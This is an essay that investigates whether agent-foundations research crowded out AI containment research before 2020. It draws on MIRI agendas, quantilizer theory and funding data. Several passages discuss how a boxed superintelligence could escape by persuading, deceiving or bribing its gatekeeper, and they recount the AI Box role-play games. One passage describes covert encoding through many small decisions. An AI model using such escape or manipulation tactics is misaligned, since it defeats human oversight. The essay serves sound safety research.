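# Did agent-foundations research crowd out AI containment research before 2020?

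## What the question is and what would answer it

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, especially systems that might one day outthink people. In the field's early years, roughly 2000 to 2020, many of its few researchers worked on the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents, now known as agent foundations. Far fewer worked on containment, or how to isolate an AI so that it can do little damage even if its aims are bad. Some people think, in retrospect, that agent foundations displaced containment research. Others answer that nobody could have studied containment properly before there were AI systems that needed it.

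### The field around 2013

Two small institutes made up most of the field. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. When the charity evaluator GiveWell surveyed the area in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), each institute still ran on about $1 million a year, and GiveWell found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject little attention until very recently.

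Researchers also had no capable models to study. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the rapid progress of neural networks to 2012, but each network of that period did only a narrow task, such as recognising images or playing Atari games. The paper describes safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical. The advanced system discussed in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, an October 2013 transcript from Open Philanthropy, was hypothetical. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked Yudkowsky to suppose that Google, perhaps in 10 or 20 years, had built a visual system about as good as the human one. He asked whether it would be safe to put such a module inside a larger AI.

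Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, told the same meeting that the institute had spent most of its history on strategy research, community-building and rationality training, and had turned to technical research only at the start of 2013. Before then, almost nobody drew a salary for agent foundations, so it can hardly have displaced anything by taking up salaries and grants.

### Agent foundations, and the problem of trusting a successor

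Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an idealised agent should make decisions, hold beliefs and reason about itself. MIRI set out the programme at the end of 2014 and gave it this name in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

Suppose an AI, call it A, wants to build a smarter version of itself, B. A cannot vet B by working out what B would do in every situation, because if A could do that, B would not be smarter. A has to reason about B in the abstract. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Now make A very careful: it acts only when it has a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. B will follow the same rule. Before switching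 B on, A would like to prove in T that B's rule is a good one:

> For every action *a*: if T proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, states that whenever T proves "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P. Let P be "*a* is safe". If A could prove in T that every action T proves safe is safe, then T would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones, and A's caution would be useless. So a consistent and careful A cannot endorse a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can endorse one that uses a weaker system, but then each later successor must use a weaker system than the one before.

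Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found partial ways round this "Löbian obstacle" for agents that use pure logic, but left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that introduced the work, Yudkowsky granted that its content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended it by analogy, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited power. People still work on the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025) sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. Mathematicians can do all of this work without an AI.

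### Containment and restricted systems

Containment, or boxing, means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect by isolating its hardware, software and communication channels. The standard example is an AI on a sealed computer whose only link to the outside world is a text channel to its programmers. Designers can also add safeguards such as a tripwire, a hidden mechanism that shuts the system down if it behaves unexpectedly.

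A restricted system is an AI made safer by limits on what it does or aims at. The best-known kind is an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at FHI, defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A myopic agent seeks reward only within a short, fixed period, so it has no reason to pursue plans whose rewards come later. A low-impact agent has a built-in incentive to leave most of the world unchanged. Restricted systems also include interruptible agents, which do not learn to prevent or invite being stopped.

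The two ideas often go together, since an oracle would naturally be kept in a box, but they fail differently. A box has to hold against whatever the AI inside wants to do, whereas a restriction, if it works, changes what the AI wants or can choose. The boundary between containment and agent foundations is also blurred. Soares and Fallenstein's list of problems includes the "shutdown problem", which is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. This is very close to interruptibility, so anyone who counts papers has to decide whether to class it as agent foundations or containment.

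Complaints of neglect go back to the start of the period. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, objected that the Singularity Institute had overlooked the difference between an "agent", which acts, and a "tool", which only computes a result and displays it. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans a route far better than he could but does not drive the car.

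### The argument that no box would hold

The argument against boxing an AI is that a superintelligence, meaning a mind much better than the best human minds in practically every field, would look for ways out that its keepers had not thought of. Even crude search programs do something like this. Soares and Fallenstein cite an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillator, that turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. If engineers sealed every physical gap, they would still have to leave some channel open, because an AI that can tell people nothing is useless to them. A superior mind could persuade, deceive or bribe the person at the other end of that channel. On this view, a box can at best delay an escape, so it is better to build an AI that does not want to leave.

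Yudkowsky put the argument into a short dialogue on his website in 2002 and made it widely known by acting it out. One player took the part of the AI and the other the part of a gatekeeper, who had to stay in a private text chat for at least two hours but could refuse to let the AI out without giving a reason. Yudkowsky, as the AI, would pay $10 if he failed to talk his way out. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, as did David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake, and Carl Shulman in August 2005. Yudkowsky then lost two games against people who had offered much larger sums, and stopped playing. Both sides had agreed to keep the conversations secret, which added greatly to the game's mystique. Other people also played it, and *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reports two wins.

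The games are thin evidence about containment, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal". Because of the secrecy, nobody can examine what worked. More importantly, his rules left out committees, independent checks and limits on the channel, which a person designing a real box would work on. There was one gatekeeper, who could not consult anybody. If the gatekeeper wanted to test a claim or inspect the AI's source code, the person playing the AI decided the result. A committee of gatekeepers appeared only in a list of ideas for later. The games showed that one person can sometimes talk another into doing something the other had sworn not to do, which is a much weaker result than people tended to take from them.

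The second speaker in the dialogue concedes a limit to the argument, replying to the first speaker's proposal of sealed hardware that it "might work if you were talking about dumber-than-human AI". A box that fails against a superintelligence may still hold a weaker system. How useful that is depends on how long one expects weaker systems to be around, and people who expected an AI to improve itself quickly from modest to overwhelming ability saw little use in containing it in the meantime. By the end of the period, the pessimistic view had become common knowledge. Yampolskiy, who had worked on containment himself, reported in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) general agreement that such methods are "at best temporary safety measures".

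### What crowding out means

Economists say that government borrowing crowds out private investment when it drives up interest rates and firms invest less as a result. Similarly, one line of research crowds out another when the second receives less money, fewer people or less standing because the first receives more. Agent foundations crowded out containment research if people would have done more containment research before 2020 had agent foundations been smaller and everything else the same. Showing that people did little containment research is not enough, because they might have done just as little if agent foundations had been smaller.

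The simplest way agent-foundations research could have crowded out containment research is through funding. A donor with a fixed budget cannot spend the same dollar on both, but containment research loses out only if someone was ready to use that dollar for it. This can be hard to judge. For example, either side could quote Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an important donor to the field, from conversation notes that GiveWell (2011) published. He said that he would like to see research on tripwires, a containment tool, but immediately added that the value of such tools was hard to assess because it was unclear when anyone would need them.

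People are scarcer than money and harder to track. A researcher who spends five years on Löb's theorem does not spend them on sandboxes. But the mathematics may have attracted people who would never have come for anything else. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that technical work attracted very able thinkers more easily than strategy research did. At the same meeting, Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. If he was right, many of the people agent foundations recruited were never candidates for containment research, and recruiting them took few researchers away from it.

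Crowding out through prestige is hard to identify. Newcomers learn from respected colleagues which problems are serious, and MIRI's agent-foundations agenda was prominent enough to shape those judgements. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, still ranked it as the largest coherent research project in technical safety. But its prestige crowded out containment research only if it kept people from giving containment a fair hearing. A student who read the case against containment, found it convincing and chose another topic would have done so even without agent foundations. The two cases look alike from the outside, so people's recollections matter as well as counts.

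### Four explanations and what each predicts

Crowding out is one of four explanations for the shortage of containment research. The second, the untestability explanation, is that people studied containment little because they had no system to test it on. Some people expressed versions of this view at the time. A reader who commented on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced capability, and had found even a primitive prototype "immensely valuable" for thinking about safety. A critic of the tiling-agents paper suggested waiting until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like. But both were objecting to agent foundations. The lack of real systems made every kind of safety research harder, so it explains the imbalance only if containment research, unlike proving theorems, requires tests. That is plausible for experiments, but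 much less so for analyzing an oracle's incentives, which Armstrong and his colleagues did on paper in 2012.

Containment may also have been neglected because the field had too few researchers to cover most of its topics. Finally, it may not have been neglected at all, either because the work went on under other names, such as interruptibility or computer security, or because researchers considered containment on its merits and gave it the modest share of attention they thought it deserved.

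| Explanation | Grants | Paper counts | Groups outside MIRI's influence | Timing after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Funders pass over containment proposals while money for agent foundations grows | Containment papers stall or fall as agent-foundations papers rise | Noticeably more containment work than inside it | Growth follows a decline in the money, people or standing of agent foundations |
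| Untestability | Few proposals for containment experiments reach any funder | Some conceptual papers, almost no experiments | As few experiments as inside it | Growth follows the arrival of capable models, whatever happens to agent foundations |
| Shortage of researchers | Small sums for every topic, and funders short of people to support | Low counts everywhere, with containment's share roughly steady | Little safety work of any kind | All topics grow together as people enter the field |
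| No real neglect | Containment and restricted systems get a fair share, partly under other labels | A respectable share once the count includes oracles, low impact and interruptibility | Steady work, perhaps in computer security | Earlier growth continues without a sharp break |

The four explanations can all be true. For example, containment might have lacked experiments because it was untestable and lacked theory because it had low standing. The columns also differ in how well they can distinguish the explanations. Funders seldom publish the proposals they decline, so grant records show what agent foundations received but rarely what containment lost. Groups outside MIRI's influence are a better test, because crowding out and untestability predict opposite results for them. The field was so small that few groups were wholly outside that influence. FHI certainly was not, but company laboratories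 and university computer scientists come closer. Timing would be the clearest test if agent foundations had kept its position while models improved. If it lost ground in the same years, the date when containment research took off fits both explanations equally well.

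## MIRI's research agendas, 2012 to 2019

Containment became less prominent in MIRI's research agendas and strategy statements over these years, while limited agents became more prominent. Containment was an open question in 2012 and a passing suggestion in 2014, and it was absent from the agendas after that. MIRI's researchers wrote in 2014 that a superintelligence might be difficult to contain, and in 2016 they called methods that depend on an AI failing to think of some strategy unsatisfactory in the long term. Half the topics in MIRI's second agenda, in 2016, concerned limited agents, and by the end of 2017 MIRI thought the most likely route to a good future involved an AI that did only a few limited tasks.

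### Open problems and the turn to mathematics

Around the start of 2012, Muehlhauser posted *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open problems for people who might work on AI safety. One of its three groups, "safe AI architectures", had ten entries. In one of them, he asked whether anyone could develop a safely confined AI or an oracle. Most of the others, such as how an agent should cope with Löb's theorem or assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, later became part of agent foundations.

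Muehlhauser accepted the philosopher David Chalmers's point that a perfectly sealed AI would be pointless because people must at least be able to observe it. He still thought there might be a way to constrain a superhuman AI so that it was useful but not dangerous. FHI had a detailed proposal, though he had many worries about how safe it was and how long it would last. He also raised the strategic question of whether researchers should aim for an oracle instead if human values were too confused to program into a machine.

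Yudkowsky was more sceptical, having argued in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that an oracle needs goals too. To give superintelligent answers, it has to plan what to learn, pick one answer out of all possible answers and improve its own code, and each of these means steering towards a narrow target. If he was right, building a safe oracle would involve many of the same problems as building a safe agent, so there was less reason to study oracles separately.

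In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", described as a stably self-improving AI with humane values (MIRI, 2013). The announcement does not mention boxes or oracles. MIRI gave three main reasons for preferring mathematics to strategy research. First, good strategy research was hard to buy because very few people knew enough to do it. Second, MIRI had a comparative advantage in the mathematics because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop it. Third, academics took to the mathematics more easily, since a mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a crisply stated problem and enjoy it without sharing MIRI's fears about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

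These are reasons for choosing problems that suit the available people and impress outsiders, not arguments against containment. Crowding out through talent and prestige would work this way, and this document fits that explanation better than any other from MIRI. But MIRI also listed what it was cutting back (outreach, introductory papers, strategy research and the more philosophical questions about Friendly AI), and containment was not on the list. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone at MIRI had a containment project to give up.

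Muehlhauser gave slightly different reasons at the October 2013 meeting that Open Philanthropy transcribed. He said that MIRI had to start making technical progress because nobody else would, and that he expected some insights about strategy to come only from doing the technical work. The first reason applied equally to containment, which almost nobody was working on either.

### The 2014 agenda

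Soares and Fallenstein used four tests to choose the problems in MIRI's first technical agenda. Each problem had to allow immediate progress and have few people already working on it. It also had to bear specifically on alignment, the task of making an AI reliably pursue beneficial goals, and be too risky to hand over to a future AI. They left out program verification, for example, because an active community was already studying it.

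Four of the agenda's six topics concern how to make an agent reason reliably. Containment comes up under another, how to make an agent tolerant of human error. Soares and Fallenstein briefly gave the usual argument against relying on containment, that restricting a superintelligence's actions "may be quite difficult", so designers should learn to build agents with no incentive to escape. Such an agent would reason as if it might be flawed in dangerous ways, and would therefore let people correct it, a property they called corrigibility. They added that research into "reliable containment mechanisms" could also prove fruitful, but did not say what it might involve.

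They did more on low-impact agents, stating a formal open problem called "domesticity" and referring readers to FHI's 2012 paper on oracles for further discussion. The problem is harder than it looks because an agent's own memory is physical, so it cannot be told to leave the physical world alone. It also cannot easily be told to avoid big changes, because whatever it does affects its programmers, who go on to affect the world in chaotic ways.

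Soares and Fallenstein considered containment and argued briefly for putting their effort elsewhere, but they never applied their own four tests to it. It would have passed at least two, since few people were studying it and it bore directly on safety. Whether anyone could have made progress on it straight away is less clear. They wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of aligning them. This is close to the untestability explanation, but at MIRI it was a reason to pursue agent foundations, because researchers without such systems could still study problems that almost any advanced AI would face. The lack of capable systems was therefore one reason MIRI chose mathematics, which makes untestability and crowding out hard to separate in its case.

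Soares and Fallenstein also expected some readers to think that an alignment agenda should put more weight on "AI constraint". They replied that a theory of reliable decision-making would give designers the concepts to judge whether a practical design was safe, and that without such a theory designers would have to rely on intuition. This is a claim about which work should come first, so a reader could accept it and still want some researchers to work on containment.

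### Taylor's quantilizer

MIRI's best-known contribution to restricted systems came a year later from Jessica Taylor, one of its research fellows. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explained that the usual model of an ideal agent picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. That goes wrong if the utility function leaves out something people care about. An agent that maximises its winnings on the stock market, for instance, has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the good actions instead of seeking the best one.

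A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction *q* and a base distribution γ, which gives every possible action a probability. The base might be how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions from best to worst by expected utility and goes down the list until the base probabilities of the actions it has passed add up to *q*. It discards the rest. Then it draws one of the remaining actions at random, keeping their relative probabilities as they were in the base. Since those probabilities add up to *q*, dividing each by *q* makes them add up to 1:

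> Q(*a*) = γ(*a*) / *q* if *a* is in the top fraction *q*, and Q(*a*) = 0 otherwise.

(If the cut falls in the middle of an action, the quantilizer keeps only part of that action's probability.) The quantilizer imitates the base distribution when *q* = 1 and approaches a maximiser as *q* shrinks towards zero.

The safety guarantee follows from the formula in one step. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does. It can be any function that is never negative, and the designers do not have to know it. Then

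> expected harm under Q = Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm under γ.

Suppose a disastrous action comes up once in every 10,000 draws from the base distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000 decisions, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most once in 100. If the disaster costs $1 million and every other action is harmless, the expected cost of a decision is $100 under the base distribution, at most $1,000 with *q* = 0.1 and at most $10,000 with *q* = 0.01. With *q* = 0.0001 the guarantee is worthless, because the agent could take the disastrous action every time without violating it. The designers therefore have to keep *q* well above the probability of disaster in the base distribution. A maximiser has no such limit and always takes the disastrous action if it scores highest.

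Taylor also proved that no other agent can do better on these terms. Because the designers do not know the true harm function, suppose they require the factor of 1/*q* to hold for every possible one. One such function assigns harm to a single action and none to the others, so the agent may not take that action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base does. The same argument caps every other action. The agent gets the most utility by taking the best action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one, as a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization*, a post from February 2019, describes the result as a frontier on which each value of *q* gives the most utility available for a given level of guaranteed protection.

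Quantilization also addresses an old objection to agents that aim for "good enough", which is that such an agent might find it easiest to build a maximiser to do the task. If building a maximiser is improbable under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it, however well that action scores.

The weak point is the base distribution, because a random draw from it has to be safe, yet its top 1% has to contain actions that complete the task. These requirements conflict for hard tasks. If people find a cure for a disease in one attempt out of a billion, *q* has to be around a billionth before the agent succeeds reliably, and the guarantee is then too weak to provide meaningful protection.

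MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that repeated decisions are also a problem. Suppose an agent with *q* = 1/8 makes two separate choices. In the base, both choices land in the top eighth only once in 64 times, but the quantilizer's always do. A harm that occurs only when both do therefore becomes 64 times as likely. Treating the pair as one decision keeps the factor at 8, but the agent must then plan all its decisions together. If it makes them separately, the factor grows exponentially with the number of decisions. For example, suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, where the base makes each equally likely and the program may at most double either probability. No single trade would look odd, but over a million minutes the trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI, which would cause harm if another computer recorded them as bits and ran the result.

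Researchers outside MIRI took up the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied it to an agent that learns from rewards, some of which are false. A maximiser seeks the state with the highest reported reward, which may well be false. A quantilizer picks at random from all the states with high reported rewards, most of which are genuine. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. MIRI was still listing follow-up work on quantilizers in its newsletters of April and May 2018. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later proved that a quantilizer whose base distribution makes every option equally likely still favours the larger set of options under most utility functions. Choosing at random among good actions therefore does not remove an agent's tendency to seek power,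 so the base distribution must also be chosen to do that.

The quantilizer is hard to reconcile with the view that agent foundations and containment were rival programmes. It is a restricted system, close in spirit to a box with a very narrow output channel. With *q* = 0.01, it does about as well as the best of 100 random tries, which is what a perfect optimiser could achieve if limited to sending fewer than seven bits to the outside world. Yet it came from MIRI, the main centre of agent-foundations research, and Taylor described it in terms of utility functions and ideal agents. It also counts against the untestability explanation, at least for theory, because she needed no AI system to define it or prove its guarantee.

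### The 2016 agenda and "task" AI

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out a second agenda for MIRI, aimed at systems that resembled the machine learning of the day. Four of its eight topics are about limited agents:

- **Conservative concepts.** A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and is asked for another should make an ordinary one, even if a tiny one is cheaper and still counts as a screwdriver.
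- **Impact measures.** A system should reach its goal without large side effects. One approach penalises it for making the world differ from how it would have been had the system done nothing. The trouble is that a system asked to build a house might then lower its score by keeping the owner out.
- **Mild optimization.** A system asked for 1,000 paperclips should not use every resource it can find to make sure it has counted correctly. Taylor's quantilizer is the most developed proposal here.
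- **Averting instrumental incentives.** Whatever its goal, a system should not want to deceive its operators, gather resources or avoid being switched off. This extends the 2014 work on corrigibility.

Taylor and colleagues thought that a conservative, low-impact and mildly optimizing superintelligence would be much easier to use safely than one that maximized its objective. Impact measures were a continuation of the "domesticity" problem from 2014, while conservative concepts and mild optimization were new topics. None of the eight topics was about boxing an AI or building an oracle.

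A principle in the agenda may explain why. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on a system's ignorance of some fact it could discover, or on its failure to think of some strategy. A box depends on such a failure, because it works only as long as the AI inside does not find a way out. The principle therefore counts against relying on a box to contain a superintelligence, but like the argument in Yudkowsky's dialogue, it leaves room for boxing a weaker system. That use of a box never came up, perhaps because Taylor and colleagues were looking only for methods that would still work on machines far more capable than any that existed.

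The same agenda also weakens the claim that researchers could not test restricted systems. Taylor and colleagues proposed building Atari-style games with deliberate, exploitable bugs and checking which agents could get a high score without using them. Researchers could have done this with the agents of 2016. A simulated enclosure with a hidden exit would have been little harder to build, although testing such weak agents might not have taught them much about stronger ones.

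By then Yudkowsky had come to see a limited AI as the practical goal. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website where he set out his views, distinguishes two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can reason across many fields. A "sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own, while a "task" AGI carries out orders of limited scope that it can complete with limited effort. A task AGI can check with its users before and during a task, and it needs no more power than the task requires. Its designers also have to specify only what counts as doing the task safely, which may be much simpler than describing everything people value. According to the entry, choosing a task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The entry also notes a drawback, which is that whoever gives orders to an obedient machine faces continual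 temptation.

In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a more than 50% chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a task AGI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, replied that a task AGI gives up a great deal for little added safety. He argued that if people have to give every instruction themselves, the system will soon be hopelessly slow compared with one that predicts what they would say. They disagreed about which kind of limit to choose, and neither defended an AI that pursues its own long-term goals without human involvement.

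On Arbital, an oracle is one kind of task AGI, and boxed AI appears as a subtopic of the same entry. The one-line description of boxing ends with "That'll make it safe, right??" This is a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that people who took limited AI seriously doubted that boxing would make an AI safe.

Yudkowsky also advised people to think about sovereigns first and list all the problems, and only then to ask which ones a task AGI would make easier, because anyone who started from the limited case might overlook some. Someone who follows this advice works on unlimited agents for years while planning to build a limited one. Yudkowsky's reason for putting restricted systems second is a considered one, but in the meantime they get as little work as if they had been crowded out.

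In December 2017, MIRI (2017) published its view of how a good future might come about, working backwards from that outcome. It argued that humanity would need a long, stable period to decide what it wanted, and that somebody would first have to end the period in which a careless AI project could cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a new technology, and that the most likely way to develop it in time was to have AGI carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks. It wanted the AGI to have only the capabilities it needed for these tasks, because each extra capability would make it harder to align.

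This strategy is built around a restricted system, but most of MIRI's research that year was on other topics. MIRI reported focusing heavily on decision theory and on agents that are part of the world they reason about. It sorted its agent-foundations work into four categories and placed most of the 2016 agenda in one of them, "robust delegation". MIRI's reason was that developers could align even a minimal AGI only if they understood its internal workings, and that they would need to choose a suitable design early on. It hoped to help by clearing up confusions about reasoning and decision-making. This focus is the best evidence in MIRI's documents that agent foundations displaced work on restricted systems, but MIRI also reported high turnover among its researchers in 2017, so it may have lacked the people to pursue both agendas.

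### New directions and secrecy

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced a further line of research that would run alongside agent foundations. MIRI was hiring engineers to build software that its researchers could use to test their intuitions. One aim was to find a new basis for optimization that would be transparent from the start, unlike the way developers train neural networks. Soares described the purpose as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He was not interested in making current systems more robust, because he thought an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align. He would presumably have raised the same objection to a project to contain current systems.

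Limited AI was still the goal. Soares explained in a footnote that the "basic alignment issues" he hoped to solve were those of getting an AGI to perform limited tasks. One of the problems he used to attract recruits was whether the amount of optimization inside an optimizer can be capped without loopholes, a question that follows naturally from mild optimization. He also included "anyhow, we could just unplug it" among his examples of the confused things people said about AI in 1998.

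In the same update Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He said that MIRI was in a hurry, and that explaining half-formed ideas took time its researchers could spend on new ones. Outsiders had also made little use of its earlier work. He added that an insight into how to align optimizers might help someone build more powerful ones, and that researchers found they thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. Muehlhauser had already warned in *So You Want to Save the World* that most work on safe architectures would also make an unfriendly AI easier to build. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to hire, raise money and get useful criticism.

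Some public work on restricted systems continued under the policy. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which carried the announcement, also listed new posts on two kinds of oracle and on problems with corrigibility. MIRI's publications are a fair guide to what its researchers were doing up to 2018, but after that the absence of papers on a subject is only weak evidence that nobody at MIRI was studying it. Soares also said that MIRI was no longer trying to influence the wider field, so if agent foundations continued to draw newcomers away from containment after 2018, it did so because of MIRI's existing reputation rather than any new effort to attract them.

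## Where the money went, 2014 to 2019

MIRI's choice to work on mathematics could have taken money from containment research only if donors would otherwise have funded containment. Until 2015, the field had so little money and so few organisations to fund that this is possible but hard to show. After that, new money arrived much faster than MIRI grew, and most of it came from funders and companies that decided for themselves what to support.

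### Farquhar's estimates

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* has the fullest figures for these years. Farquhar, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines. He tried to count money in the year researchers used it, not the year a funder announced it. For the grants the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded in 2015, for example, he assumed no spending that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. For companies, he estimated from conversations how much time each researcher spent on safety, and counted a full-time researcher as $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

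| $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |
| Technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 | 5.67 |
| of which MIRI (the only non-profit) | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| of which companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| of which universities | 0 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
| MIRI's share of all spending | 54% | 50% | 28% | 20% |
| MIRI's share of technical spending | 100% | 70% | 40% | 37% |

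(Farquhar called the 2017 column a very loose guess. His separate forecasts for that year add up to $10.1 million, not $10.5 million, which would put MIRI's share of all spending at 21%.)

In 2014, all the work that Farquhar classed as technical research happened at MIRI. He classed the other $0.8 million, which belonged to FHI, as strategy, but noted that FHI also did a little technical work. Armstrong was studying oracles at FHI, so that figure includes some research on restricted systems.

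MIRI's budget kept growing after 2014, but most of the new money for technical research went elsewhere. Technical spending rose by $3.7 million between 2014 and 2016. MIRI accounted for $0.9 million of that increase, and research elsewhere, which had no funding in 2014, accounted for the other $2.8 million. MIRI's share of technical spending fell by more than half, whereas it should have held steady or risen if agent foundations had been absorbing the field's new money.

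Containment does not seem to have gained from the change. Farquhar gave each technical programme a short label. MIRI's was "logic", and the others included verification, transparency, deep reinforcement learning and "value loading", which means getting an AI to adopt the right values. No programme was labelled containment or oracles. The labels are broad enough to hide a small containment project, but probably not a large one.

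MIRI mattered more to the field than its share of spending suggests, because companies pay their researchers much more. Farquhar estimated that a lightly funded researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI would count for about ten times as much in his spending figures, without necessarily doing more work. If a company researcher had cost $150,000 instead of $300,000, MIRI would have had 48% of technical spending in 2016. At the end of that year, MIRI had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps two between them. MIRI still had more experienced technical safety researchers than any company, so its falling share of spending is a poor measure of its ability to attract people.

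However, MIRI's budget also paid for operations, outreach and, from 2016, the second agenda, half of whose topics concerned limited agents. MIRI's percentages are therefore upper limits on the share that went to agent foundations.

Farquhar also left out mainstream computer science on verification, control, auditing and transparency, because its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to find. The totals therefore omit engineers' work on isolating untrusted programs from the rest of a computer, which the "no real neglect" explanation suggests already covered much of what an AI box would need. The estimates can show that agent foundations lost ground within the AI safety community, but not how much money the world spent on containment.

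### The open call of 2015

In January 2015, Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found, for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI used part of it for the field's first formal call for proposals. Researchers submitted short summaries by 1 March, and FLI invited some of them to submit full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and a panel chose the winners in late June. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers asked for $105 million. Thirty-seven of them won grants. FLI has reported the total awarded as $6.5 million, $7 million and $7.1 million in different places, but the amounts in its list of grants add up to $6.7 million.

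The call is a useful test because MIRI did not decide who got the money. MIRI applied and won two grants, $250,000 for its own research and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project, together 4.5% of the total. The test is imperfect because Tallinn was a donor to the field and several winners came from the same small community as MIRI. But most of the applicants and winners were university researchers with no obligations to MIRI.

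A containment proposal would have been eligible for a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* listed verification, validity, security and control as computer science topics, and described control as how to keep meaningful human control over an AI once it is running. However, two criteria might have counted against containment. FLI gave priority to research that would still help if AI far exceeded its abilities at the time, so a reviewer who believed that no box could hold a superintelligence might have marked a proposal down, although FLI also welcomed near-term work that could be a first step. FLI also wanted to fund research that ordinary science funders would not support, which made a conventional computer security project a poor candidate.

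The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes every winning project, so the panel's choices can be counted by topic. A grant counts toward a topic if its summary or technical abstract makes that topic the project's main subject. A looser count adds grants where the topic is a substantial part of the project or closely related to it. Each count includes a grant only once.

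| Topic | Main subject | Looser count |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | none | 1 grant, $50,000 (0.7% of the money) |
| Restricted systems | 2 grants, $250,000 (3.7%) | 5 grants, $921,650 (13.7%) |
| Agent foundations | 2 grants, $286,750 (4.3%) | 3 grants, $629,477 (9.4%) |

No winner proposed to study how to isolate an AI. The closest proposal, which was more about detecting misbehaviour than confining an AI, came from Adrian Weller of Cambridge. He received $50,000 for one year to study AI agents that police other AI agents. The policing agents would report unusual behaviour and might set traps for agents that misbehaved. Weller also planned to ask whether it was wise to let them act against offenders.

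Two other projects were not containment research, though they might look like it. Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne won $98,532 to build tools for finding weaknesses in machine-learning systems, but he aimed to protect the systems from people, which is the opposite of what containment does. Heather Roff of Denver won $136,918 to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons should mean, which is a question of law and policy.

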